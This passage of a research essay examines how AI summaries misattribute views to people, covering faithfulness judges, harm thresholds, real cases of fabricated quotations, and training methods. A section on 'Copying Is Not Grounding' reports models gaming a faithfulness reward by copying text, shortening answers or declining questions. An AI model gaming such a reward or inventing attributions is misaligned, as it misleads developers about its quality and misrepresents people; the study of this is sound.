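"Changed meaning" covers ways a summary can misreport what a speaker meant, including exaggeration, turning a question into a statement and misreading an idiom. Both judges did little better than guessing on this error. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerate changes of meaning that the annotators did not, and they describe their own labels for this error as moderately harsh. The low scores may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what counts as an error, as well as failure to notice the change.

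### Rules that disagree about inference

The studies also disagree about which inferences count as errors.

| Rule | Inferences it accepts | Probable verdict on sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ferracane and colleagues, for annotators | Logical inferences and common knowledge | Error |
| FaithBench | Those that common sense or reasoning supports and readers welcome, which it labels "benign" | Benign or questionable |
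| Min and colleagues, for the Adjudicator | Reasonable implications that the original meaning explicitly supports | Unclear |
| Min and Song, for the faithfulness judge | Those that follow naturally from the transcript | Pass |
| Ramnath and colleagues | None that changes or adds to what speakers said | Error |

Ding and colleagues took their documents from the FaithBench benchmark. Its "benign" class allows for additions that readers welcome, but whether an addition is welcome depends on the reader. The councillor's opponents might welcome sentence 4 more than she would. FaithBench also has a "questionable" class for cases on which people would differ. Ding and colleagues found the two classes hard to apply consistently. According to one summary, a golfer who had hit two holes-in-one had tied "the record". One of four annotators labelled this benign and two labelled it questionable. Ding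 and colleagues call it fabricated, because the record in the article was for the five holes-in-one that all the players combined hit that day.

The rule for the Adjudicator is hard to apply to sentence 4 because the rule combines implication with explicit support. An implication is something the speaker left unstated, so it isn't clear what would count as explicit support for it. One annotator could pass sentence 4 as a reasonable implication, while another could reject it because the councillor never mentioned moving the money.

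Min and Song's faithfulness prompt allows reasonable inference, but their completeness prompt, which tests whether the summary covers the important remarks, forbids commonsense inference. Sentence 4 could therefore pass as faithful and still earn no credit for reporting the leak. Using both rules is defensible, because the faithfulness prompt tests what a summary may add and the completeness prompt tests what it has left out. But a reader who sees only the faithfulness score won't know that it allows inferences.

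Labelled inferences score worst under the DIAL-SUMMER rule. One of its examples is a summary saying that someone asked an AI assistant for a steak recipe, "probably because they were hungry". Ramnath and colleagues count this as an error, even with the word "probably", because the summarizer added its own explanation. The labelled version of sentence 4 would probably be an error under the same rule. A developer who used this score to choose between models, or as a reward in training, would discourage the labels that the sixth view recommends. The more lenient rules have the opposite weakness, because they can pass the inference whether or not the summary labels it.

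### Human labels as the standard

Researchers usually grade a check by how closely it agrees with human annotators, but the annotators often disagree with each other. Min and colleagues measured annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For judgements of faithfulness, alpha was 0.58 overall, 0.67 for news and only 0.50 for meetings. These figures may overstate how much the annotators would agree independently, because they had all seen the same arguments and tentative verdict before deciding.

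The best check also depends on the type of text. AlignScore, an entailment model, correlated with human scores at 0.73 on news, 0.56 on meetings and 0.28 on conversations about bookings. FineSurE, which uses a language model as judge, correlated at 0.42 on news and 0.70 on meetings. A developer who picks a check because it does well on news may therefore pick a weaker one for council meetings.

Annotators may also overlook a single bad sentence in a good summary. Under the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. If each sentence scores 1 or 0, the summary should get the lowest of those scores, so a summary with four sound sentences and one invented motive should score 0. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people respond more to the average, which would be 0.8. They had five language models judge the sentences separately, then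 compared the minimum and the average with the benchmark's label for the whole summary. On two of the four benchmarks, all five judges' averages correlated better with the label than their minimums did. On each of the other two, this was true for three of the five judges.

Careless judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm reduces the minimum to 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes a judge could make before the comparison became unreliable, and all five judges stayed within the limit.

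I don't think the two benchmarks with the clearest results are the best evidence, though. For AggreFact-Other, the researchers discarded 54 per cent of the sentences they sampled because they were fragments or unclear. In HaluEval, half of the summaries are reference summaries counted as faithful. Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT, so its labels may not reflect any person's impression of a whole summary.

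A second analysis is more convincing because it used human labels for individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues split those sentences into smaller claims, and the average beat the minimum in all ten comparisons. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had labeled faithful but in which all five judges had faulted the same claim, and confirmed an error in nine. One sentence referred to a possible battle over who owned a catalogue, when the source contained only a question about what would happen to it. Another contained a mistake close to the one in sentence 6, stating that a city *will* provide land for housing when the source contained only a recommendation to approve the terms.

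If human raters tolerate such errors, a check that agrees with their labels may also let them through. This matters for attribution because one false sentence about a person can do harm even when the rest of the summary is accurate.

### Whether models recognize implicatures

A check can assess sentence 4 correctly only if the model it uses recognizes implicatures. In a 2023 study, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested models on exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves," where the reply means no. GPT-4 did about as well as people when prompted to reason step by step. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so they can probably interpret most such hints.

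But each of those replies had one correct reading, yes or no, whereas the councillor's remark has three plausible ones. VeriGray and DIAL-SUMMER don't score implicatures separately either. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly on the nearest category, "changed meaning". A judge that recognizes a hint must also decide what to do about it. Noticing the councillor's hint gives a judge a reason to pass sentence 4, while a judge that misses it will reject the sentence without having understood her.

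Developers could test for this by running a check twice, once on the original transcript and once on a copy in which the councillor adds, "I was glad we built the pool." A good check should give these results:

| Sentence | Original transcript | Transcript with the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2. More than £300,000 went to the pool | Supported | Supported |
| 4. The pool money should have gone to the roof | Suggested | Not supported |
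| 7. She cares little about swimmers | Not supported | Not supported |

If the disclaimer changes the verdict, the sentence probably rests on an implicature, and the summary should label it or leave it out. If a check passes sentence 4 in both versions, it is probably only matching words. The disclaimer must not contradict her stated facts, because that would change the verdict on those as well. The test also can't show that she intended the implicature.

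### What a high score says about an attribution

Suppose two assistants summarize the same meeting in ten claims each. The first summary has nine accurate claims and one invented one, that the councillor cares little about swimmers. The second has eight accurate claims and two reasonable, clearly labelled inferences. If a faithfulness check counts every inference as an error, the first summary scores 90 per cent and the second 80. If it accepts reasonable inferences, the second scores 100 per cent, even if the assistant replaces the labels with "she thinks".

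A high score on a faithfulness check is decent evidence that a summary gets names, figures and events right, especially if the check is strict and its developers tested it on similar texts. It is much weaker evidence that the people in the summary said or thought what the summary attributes to them. To establish that, someone has to find the source passage for each attribution and decide whether the person asserted it. If the person didn't, the reviewer also has to check whether the summary makes clear whose inference it is.

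## What a wrong attribution costs in debates, documents and user messages

Even after reading the right passage, reviewers will often be unsure whether the councillor meant her remark about the roof and the pool as a complaint. The confidence a summarizer needs before it writes "she thinks" depends on the benefit of a correct attribution and the harm of a false one.

### A threshold for attributing

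Let p be the probability that an inference is right, B the benefit of attributing it correctly, and H the harm of attributing it falsely. B and H are measured relative to leaving the inference out, which has a value of 0. Attributing it has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when p > H/(B + H). A system should attribute the inference only when p is above that threshold.

Two made-up ratios of harm to benefit illustrate the threshold. If a false attribution does as much harm as a correct one does good (H = B), the threshold is 0.5, and the summarizer can attribute any view the person more likely than not holds. If it does nine times as much harm (H = 9B), the threshold is 0.9, because one mistake cancels the benefit of nine correct attributions. In the earlier illustration, the chance that the councillor thinks the pool money went to the wrong place was about 63 per cent,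 so the summarizer could attribute that view to the councillor under the first threshold but not the second.

An inference that is too uncertain to attribute plainly can still be worth including with a label. Suppose H is still 9B, and a label preserves 0.8B of the benefit and cuts the harm to B. Labelling is then better than silence when p > 1/(0.8 + 1), or about 0.56, so 63 per cent is enough. Plain attribution now has to be better than labelling as well as silence. Compared with a label, it gains an extra 0.2B when it is right and does an extra 8B of harm when it is wrong, so its threshold rises from 0.9 to 8/8.2, or about 0.98. A summarizer that can label its inferences should therefore write "she thinks" less often than one that can't.

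The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If a model assigns its inferences a probability of 95 per cent but only 80 per cent of them are right, then with H = 9B each attribution results in an average net loss of B.

Adding B and H together is also open to a moral objection, because they fall on different people. Readers get a slightly more informative summary, while the councillor bears a risk she never agreed to, that of seeming to oppose the pool. Anyone persuaded by this objection can give harm to the person named more weight than convenience to readers, which amounts to raising H.

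### What raises or lowers the harm

The harm done by a wrong attribution depends partly on what is at stake. Misreporting which sandwiches a councillor wants at the next meeting does less harm than misreporting her view of a planning application she will vote on.

H also depends on whether she can correct the summary. Suppose H = 9B when nobody can correct it. If she sees a draft, catches eight in nine mistakes before anyone relies on them, and can correct them with almost no trouble, H falls to B and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

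Showing readers the source should also help, but perhaps not much. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants could read AI summaries alongside the user reviews they were based on. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. A warning would probably have done little for those readers, who were already sceptical.

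*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) gives some reason to think that people who attended a meeting may not notice a mistake in its summary. The researchers recruited 331 people to watch an animated video in which a red car approaches a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turns and hits a pedestrian. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary that was either accurate or contained false details. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Participants then took a recognition test on the original video. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), those who had read an accurate summary got the key details right 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 44.8 per cent for those who had read a misleading one. Believing that an AI wrote the summary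 made no difference, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it.

The effect is large, but the experiment concerned a filmed accident, not anyone's views. A summary that swaps one road sign for another contradicts something the participant saw. The claim "She thinks the pool money should have gone to the roof" may contradict nothing her colleagues heard, since it only answers a question her remark left open. That could make the false version even easier to absorb, but Sim and colleagues did not test this.

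Other experiments mostly point in the same direction. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, then gave them an AI-generated report a day later. Errors in such a report can distort what people remember and how they perceive the incident. A conference abstract by the same researchers, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes two safeguards that gave only partial protection, one of which was having people actively review the report.

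The exception is *Slip Through the Chat*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues. In this study, 180 people read an article and then got either nothing further, an honest or misleading summary, or a conversation with an honest or misleading chatbot. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the misleading chatbot increased false memories, but that the misleading summary did not clearly do so. However, each of the five groups had only about 36 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

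If the council wants members to check a summary of their meeting, it would be safer to have them first write down what they remember, or to give them the recording.

### Debates

In a debate, some readers benefit from a wrong attribution. If a summary wrongly describes the councillor as "committed to" closing the pool, a rival who wants voters to believe that can cite the summary without inventing anything himself. His audience may not have the time or desire to check her words.

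AI assistants sometimes alter what people said in the news. In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which four assistants answered 100 questions about the news and BBC journalists reviewed the answers. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13 per cent were altered or did not appear in the article. A larger European Broadcasting Union study, published that October, covered about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31 per cent of them. Models have improved a great deal since, so current rates may be lower. The sourcing problems also include crediting the wrong outlet, and neither figure separately measures how often assistants report an implication as a stated view.

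In April 2026, *The New York Times* falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had changed parties turncoats. According to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the remark was "an A.I.-generated summary of his views about Canadian politics" that the AI tool had turned into a quotation. The reporter had not checked it.

The summary might have been a fair description of what Poilievre thinks of those politicians. An assistant that had written "Poilievre is highly critical of members who changed parties" might have done no harm. But once the sentence was in quotation marks, both his supporters and his opponents could react to a word he hadn't used.

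The New York Times took 17 days to correct a fabricated quotation it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, even though he is one of the most closely watched people in Canada. The article came out on 14 April and the paper corrected it on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. A reader had searched Poilievre's March speeches without finding the quotation and asked the reporter on 15 April where it came from, Michelle Cyca writes in an article for *The Walrus*, which Unpublished reposted as *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. A town councillor has far fewer people checking what newspapers or assistants say about her, so her chance of a correction may be close to zero.

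Readers also act on summaries. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study from the University of California, San Diego, in which 84 per cent of people said they would buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52 per cent after reading the original reviews. Shopping is not much like voting, but the summaries and the reviews concerned the same products, so how someone reports opinions can apparently change what readers decide to do.

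For political debates, H should usually be several times B, and a threshold of at least 0.9 seems about right for any contested view.

### Documents

A document's author is usually absent when an assistant summarizes it, and may never learn that the summary exists. People who pass the summary on are responsible for checking it, but a plausible misquotation is hard to notice.

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes wrong attributions in his own book about AI and truth. He used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Five days after publication, a reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, and he eventually found 26 that did not hold up. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it. For the new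 edition, he quoted her correctly and texted her to confirm the wording. Meanwhile, organizers cancelled events and a podcast scrapped an episode it had already recorded.

Rosenbaum thinks the AI "fixed" some quotations that it could improve. He has an obvious interest in blaming the software, though he accepts that catching the errors was his job. More usefully, he observes that editors caught dead links and quotations with no source but missed some of the mistakes that read well.

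This matters for the decision rule because p and H are not independent. An absurd attribution, such as one in which the councillor wants to fill the pool with concrete, has a low p, and somebody will probably correct it. A plausible one has a higher p, but people are much less likely to correct it if it is false. So a summarizer shouldn't be less careful just because an inference sounds like something the person would say.

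Courts have begun to consider who is liable for statements like these. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone typed the name of a Munich publisher, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, mixing in information about other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

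Google argued that it was only displaying what other websites said. The court disagreed because the overview reworded and reorganized the material and, more importantly, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court therefore treated those claims as Google's own statements, for which Google is directly liable.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and check. The court said that the possibility of refuting a statement through further research does not excuse whoever made it. The overview was a complete answer that readers could understand on its own, and nothing in it warned them that it might be unreliable. The court compared these readers to people who read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. It also said that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's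 AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google has nonetheless repeated the argument that people can "dig deeper and verify".

Another part of the reasoning was that the publishers might have had nobody to sue if Google were liable only for obvious violations that someone reported. They couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. The councillor would have the same problem if a summary invented a plan to close the pool, because the transcript it cites would be accurate.

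The publishers' lawyers had written to Google on 2 February to get the text corrected. Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that email address, so they resubmitted it through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the April hearing the text had changed, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other company.

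The ruling is a limited guide to summaries of people's views because it is a preliminary decision about what two companies did, and the court rejected part of their request. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal. But the law firm SKW Schwarz discusses a second German decision that also treats AI output as the provider's own statement, with different reasoning. German courts can also treat a claim about someone's state of mind as a factual claim, so a false "she thinks" could in principle lead to the same result. Judges interpret such a sentence by what a reasonable and unbiased audience would take it to mean, regardless of what the provider intended.

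Labelling the claim as an inference would not have helped Google here, because "the reviews suggest that this publisher runs scams" would still have been false and damaging. A label helps more when the inference is about a person's view, because the summary then no longer claims that the person holds that view.

### User messages

When an assistant restates a user's own message, the user can object. The assistant can therefore guess more freely, and sometimes the user needs it to guess.

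Counsellors sometimes attribute unstated views to their clients on purpose. In motivational interviewing, a method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are ambivalent about changing, a *simple reflection* repeats or rephrases what the client said. A *complex reflection* adds something the client left unspoken. If a man says "My wife keeps going on about my drinking", the counsellor might answer, "You're worried about what it's doing to the marriage." He can agree or say he is merely sick of hearing about it, and the counsellor learns something either way. Carl Rogers, the psychologist most closely associated with reflecting feelings, wrote in 1986 that he was really testing whether he had understood the client.

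The evidence for the practice is mixed. In 2018 Robert Elliott and colleagues combined 82 samples, covering more than 6,000 clients, and found a correlation of .28 between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes. Ratings of how empathic the therapist seemed predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist guessed what the client was experiencing. Elliott and others then reviewed reflections specifically in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023) and found almost no relation between using them and outcomes. So feeling understood seems to help people, but there is little evidence that guessing at their unspoken meaning produces this feeling by itself. The stronger reason for an assistant to reflect a guess back is that the user can correct it.

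Users won't always correct a wrong attribution. David Rennie interviewed 14 therapy clients in the early 1990s while they listened to recordings of their sessions, and found that they often kept quiet about disagreements out of deference to the therapist. People may defer less to software, but someone who is upset or in a hurry might also leave a wrong guess uncorrected.

The assistant can make it easier for users to object by asking them whether an inference is right. Let p be the probability that it is right, B the benefit of using a right inference, H the harm of using a wrong one, and k the time and annoyance of asking. If the user answers truthfully, asking has an expected value of pB − k, since the assistant uses the inference only when it is right. Asking is better than attributing without asking when k < (1 − p)H, and better than leaving the inference out when k < pB. With p = 0.63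 and H = B, asking is the best choice when k < 0.37B. It is easily worth asking "Do you want me to book non-stop flights?" when the tickets are expensive, but not worth asking someone to confirm that "thx" means "thanks".

In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, a model condensed each participant's written belief into a single sentence. It was instructed to describe the belief in a way the person "would concur with" and to leave out the supporting evidence. Participants then saw the sentence and rated how strongly they believed it, and the experiment used that rating as an outcome. The participant is the one person who can judge whether the summary is right, but a low rating is ambiguous, because she may doubt the theory or may think the model has misstated her version of it. Asking "Is this what you meant?" before "How strongly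 do you believe it?" would separate the two.

### Notes the user never sees

An assistant may also save its guess. Many assistants now keep notes about their users, and these can contain inferences such as "prefers short answers" or "is anxious about money". If the user never sees a note, she can't object to it, even though she was there when the assistant wrote it.

The threshold rises when an assistant stores an inference as a note, because nobody corrects the note and the doubt attached to the original guess tends to disappear. Repeated use doesn't itself change the threshold, H/(B + H), because it multiplies the benefit of a correct note as well as the harm of a false one.

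*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) shows how plausible errors persist in an AI agent's notes. The researchers corrupted some of the transcripts from which the agent took notes for its text memory. When they mixed in random text, including passages of *Moby-Dick*, the agent noticed. After one run in which 40 per cent of the text was random, its memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted and nothing from the novel. When the researchers instead rewrote the transcripts with plausible wrong details, the agent stored those details as fact and used them to answer questions. Rosenbaum's editors had similar trouble catching plausible errors.

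Notes about a person's opinions can affect what she gets to read. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave short memory notes about a user to agents built on six models and recorded which news outlets the agents cited. Notes that the user was a Republican, distrusted the media or preferred particular outlets shifted the citations. A note about houseplants produced no detectable change, so the content of the notes mattered. The effect of a note that the user was a Democrat was less certain. Citations shifted compared with the houseplant note, but the comparison with no note was inconclusive.

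The study didn't examine whether the notes were true. But suppose a user complains about her tax bill and an assistant notes that she is a Republican. She may then get a different selection of news for months without knowing why. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec requires distinguishing what users said from what the model inferred, which addresses the problem of recording a guess as if she had said it. For her to know why her news changed, the assistant also has to show her the note.

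A wrong attribution in case notes carries more serious risks, since a social worker or doctor may act on it years later. In a 2020 survey by Sigall Bell and colleagues, 21 per cent of American patients who had read their doctors' notes reported a mistake, and 42 per cent of those thought it was serious. The notes mostly predate AI scribes, so the survey shows how much correction depends on access but is not evidence of whether software does better or worse. When a note contains a wrong inference about a patient's state of mind, such as "she is reluctant to take her medication", the patient is probably the only person who can recognize the error.

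### The cost of leaving something out

All of this favours caution, but an assistant can also do harm by leaving out something true. In the first part of their study, Sim and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to write factual summaries of the accident videos. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, although little else happens in the 25-second clip.

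A check that looks only for false statements can miss an omission. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), researchers changed a report's description of the swelling in some lymph nodes near the lung from "mild" to "marked", then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a short summary that a patient could understand. The summary did not reflect the change. GPT-5, acting as judge, gave it full marks for factual faithfulness and zero for sensitivity to the edit. The researchers chose this case to show that the two scores can differ, so it doesn't indicate how often they do.

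Implied warnings are even easier to lose, because the writer may not realize she is giving one. Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord: "The boiler's playing up again and the kids keep getting headaches. Anyway, could someone look at the damp in the hall?" The summary "Tenant wants the damp inspected" covers her request but omits the faulty boiler and the headaches, which can be signs of potentially fatal carbon monoxide poisoning.

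B is the benefit over leaving the inference out, so here it includes the harm that a warning could prevent. If that is 49 times the cost of a needless visit, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent. An assistant that puts the chance of a leak at 5 per cent should pass the warning on, even though it will be wrong 19 times in 20. (If it sends so many false alarms that the repairs team stops reading them, B shrinks and the threshold has to go up.)

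None of this justifies writing "The tenant thinks the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide." She may not suspect a leak, and the repairs team doesn't need to know what she thinks. The summary can give the same warning without making a claim about her beliefs: "She also mentioned a faulty boiler and the children's headaches, which can be signs of carbon monoxide."

The choice is harder when the danger comes from another person. A woman writes to a housing charity, "I can only message while he's at work." She may be afraid of her partner, or she may share a computer with him. If she is afraid, the next adviser needs to know. But a note that says "afraid of her partner" could put her in danger if he ever sees it, and could lead to an unwelcome intervention if it is wrong. B and H are both very large, so their ratio gives little guidance. The assistant can quote her sentence and add "Check when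 it is safe to contact her," which is the right precaution on either reading. The adviser can then ask her.

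## Training models against attribution errors and auditing the result

A developer who wants an assistant to quote that woman's message instead of writing "afraid of her partner" can put the rule in the assistant's instructions or train it to prefer the quotation. Training can also accidentally teach the assistant to prefer the inference.

### How training can create the error

Models usually learn to summarize in two stages. They first imitate summaries that people or other models have written. Then they write several summaries of the same source, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the example summaries routinely say "she thinks" where the source only hints at a view, the model will learn to do the same. If the grader gives higher scores for inferring unstated views but can't tell a sound inference from an invented one, it will reward both.

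Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, designed a reward for summaries of conversations with several speakers. A language model scores each summary on four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Rank in the stated priority order |
|---|---|---|
| Key information | 40% | 1 |
| Inference and implicit understanding | 30% | 3 |
| Faithfulness and precision | 20% | 2 |
| Conciseness and clarity | 10% | 4 |

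The scoring model's prompt contains weights and a priority order that contradict each other. Suppose the model marked each criterion from 0 to 1 and added the weighted marks. A literal report of the councillor's remark might get full marks for everything except inference and total 0.7. "She thinks the pool money should have gone to the roof" might get full marks for everything except faithfulness and total 0.8. Under the priority order, the literal report should win. A labelled inference could beat both with 0.95 if it lost only half the marks for conciseness and the model accepted the label as faithful.

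The scorer gives a single mark from 1 to 5, so it isn't clear how it resolves the conflict. The first criterion also rewards inference, since it asks for "any implied motivation if present", and it requires the summary to include the request, the refusal and the insistence. That list seems to describe one particular conversation, so a model summarizing a conversation without a refusal might get a higher mark by inventing one.

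Before applying this reward, Mei and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, write out its reasoning for each English training conversation. It examined the turns, inferred the speakers' motives, extracted the main content and checked the result against the conversation. The smaller model learned to imitate this reasoning. They then trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes a group of summaries and training favours those that score above the group's average. The total reward also included similarity to a human-written summary and a suitable length.

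On SAMSum, a collection of short English chats, adding the four-criterion score raised measured faithfulness from 0.685 to 0.835. Faithfulness here is the share of a summary's claims that a separate classifier labels as supported by the conversation. The human-written summaries scored only 0.755, either because the classifier makes mistakes or because their writers also added inferences.

A reward that gives inference more weight than faithfulness still improved faithfulness, which is somewhat reassuring. But Mei and colleagues added all four criteria at once, so the result doesn't show what effect the 30 per cent weight for inference had. The classifier tests whether a claim can be inferred from the conversation, so it may pass sentence 4. Another model supplied the "human preference" scores. The comparisons with GPT models also need caution, because all six have identical word-overlap scores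 on the English chats and on a separate Chinese dataset, which is almost certainly a mistake. A better test would be to train two copies of a model with the weights for inference and faithfulness swapped, then count the unsupported attributions in each copy's summaries.

### Preference pairs that differ in one attribution

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of summaries of the same source, one preferred and one rejected. Let x be the source, y⁺ the preferred summary, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original model. DPO minimizes

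−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred summary gains probability relative to the rejected one.

To target attribution, a developer could write two summaries that are identical except for one sentence:

- **Preferred:** "She did not say so, but the comparison suggests that the money could have gone to the roof."
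- **Rejected:** "She thinks the pool money should have gone to the roof."

The log probability of a summary is the sum of the log probabilities of its word-pieces, each given the text before it. The text before the changed sentence therefore contributes equally to both summaries and cancels out. The model learns from the attribution and the text after it, and has little opportunity to learn to favor longer or more formal summaries.

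A model trained only on such pairs might start adding "she did not say so" to everything. The developer should therefore use each pair twice, with two versions of the transcript. In the second version the councillor adds, "That money should have gone to the roof," and the other sentence becomes the preferred one. The model then has to use the transcript to choose the right sentence. No published study seems to have tested this proposal.

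Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, tested something similar. They took good summaries, replaced names and other details with false ones, and rewrote one or more sentences to add unsupported information. The original was the preferred summary and the altered version was the rejected one. They trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with these faithfulness scores:

| Parameters | Before training | After imitating good summaries | After DPO |
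|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO's advantage over imitation disappears in the larger models, possibly because they already make few mistakes of this kind. If so, they could still have plenty to learn about hints and motives.

The score also depended on how the summaries were damaged. For the smallest model, swapping details alone scored 0.71, which is worse than imitation. Rewriting a single sentence as well raised the score to 0.77, but rewriting at least half of the text brought it back to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues argue that when the two summaries differ too much, the model learns the style of the preferred one instead of its faithfulness. This is a good reason to change only one attribution at a time.

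Developers who can't write thousands of pairs of summaries by hand usually have people or software choose between summaries a model has already written, and the chosen summary is sometimes the less accurate one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes a way to correct such pairs using a label for whether each answer is factual. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, build their pairs from several automatic checks, so that no single check determines which summary is preferred.

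Software may also favor the summary with the fewest claims, since it has fewer chances to be wrong. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) therefore accepts a pair of summaries only if they contain nearly the same number of claims. For attributions, the developer would also need to match the number of speakers each summary mentions.

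### Quoting more and explaining less

A developer can also skip the pairs and use a faithfulness checker's score as the reward. The usual score, R, is the share of the model's sentences that the source supports. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show how a model can raise R without getting better at writing supported sentences. They studied answers based on retrieved passages, but developers could use the same reward for summaries.

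The source nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. Let s_c be the supported share of copied sentences, s_a the supported share of sentences in the model's own words, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. Then

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

In one dataset, human annotators found that 1.9 per cent of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2 per cent of the others. At those rates, if models are scored on the share of their sentences that are supported, a model that copies 40 per cent of its sentences scores about 0.92, and one that copies everything scores 0.98. A model can therefore raise its score by copying more, without making the sentences it writes itself any more reliable.

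A summary that only repeated "The school roof still leaks, and last year we spent £400,000 on the pool" would get a perfect score. But readers would have to work out for themselves why the councillor mentioned the pool, and a page of such quotations would summarize very little.

Pham and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and recorded what happened:

| Training | Checker's score | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined |
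|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% |
| GRPO with the checker's score | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying instead | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% |
| DPO with pairs ranked by the checker | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% |
| DPO with pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 6.1% |

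Plain GRPO achieved the highest score, but the share of answers containing the known correct answer fell from 45.5 to 27.6 per cent. The penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then declined most questions, and 67 per cent of its sentences were so empty that they needed no evidence, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

Another weakness of GRPO is that it normally gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. If "She cares little about swimmers" appears in an otherwise excellent summary, training can make that sentence more likely along with the good ones. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 59 per cent of the empty sentences whose probability it changed.

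Pham and colleagues' remedy is to score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of its words belong to runs of five or more words copied from the source.
2. The question alone does not support it.
3. The source does support it.

They then compare each sentence with every other sentence sampled for that question. Across four models and five datasets, this reduced the error rate among sentences in the model's own words by a median of 38 per cent, and the answers contained 46 per cent more supported sentences of that kind. Human annotators who checked one model found that the unsupported share fell from 33.2 to 24.8 per cent.

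The method would need some changes before developers used it for summaries of people's views. Its first test gives no credit for quotations, but a short quotation is often the best way to report a disputed remark. A developer could exempt text in quotation marks, up to a limit. The trained models also declined fewer of the questions that the passages didn't answer, and an automatic judge preferred the original model's refusals in those cases. A model with the same fault would guess at the councillor's view of the pool in a summary instead of saying that she gave none.

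The checker's accuracy also limits how good the reward can be. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) trained checkers on sentences from faithful summaries and from summaries of deliberately falsified documents. Their best checker reached a balanced accuracy of 78.5 per cent, averaged over eight tests in seven languages. The checker that Pham and colleagues used as their reward averaged 76.1 per cent on the same tests. The falsified documents contradict the originals, and a checker trained mainly on such contradictions may not learn to reject sentence 4, which contradicts nothing the councillor said.

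### A source passage for every attribution

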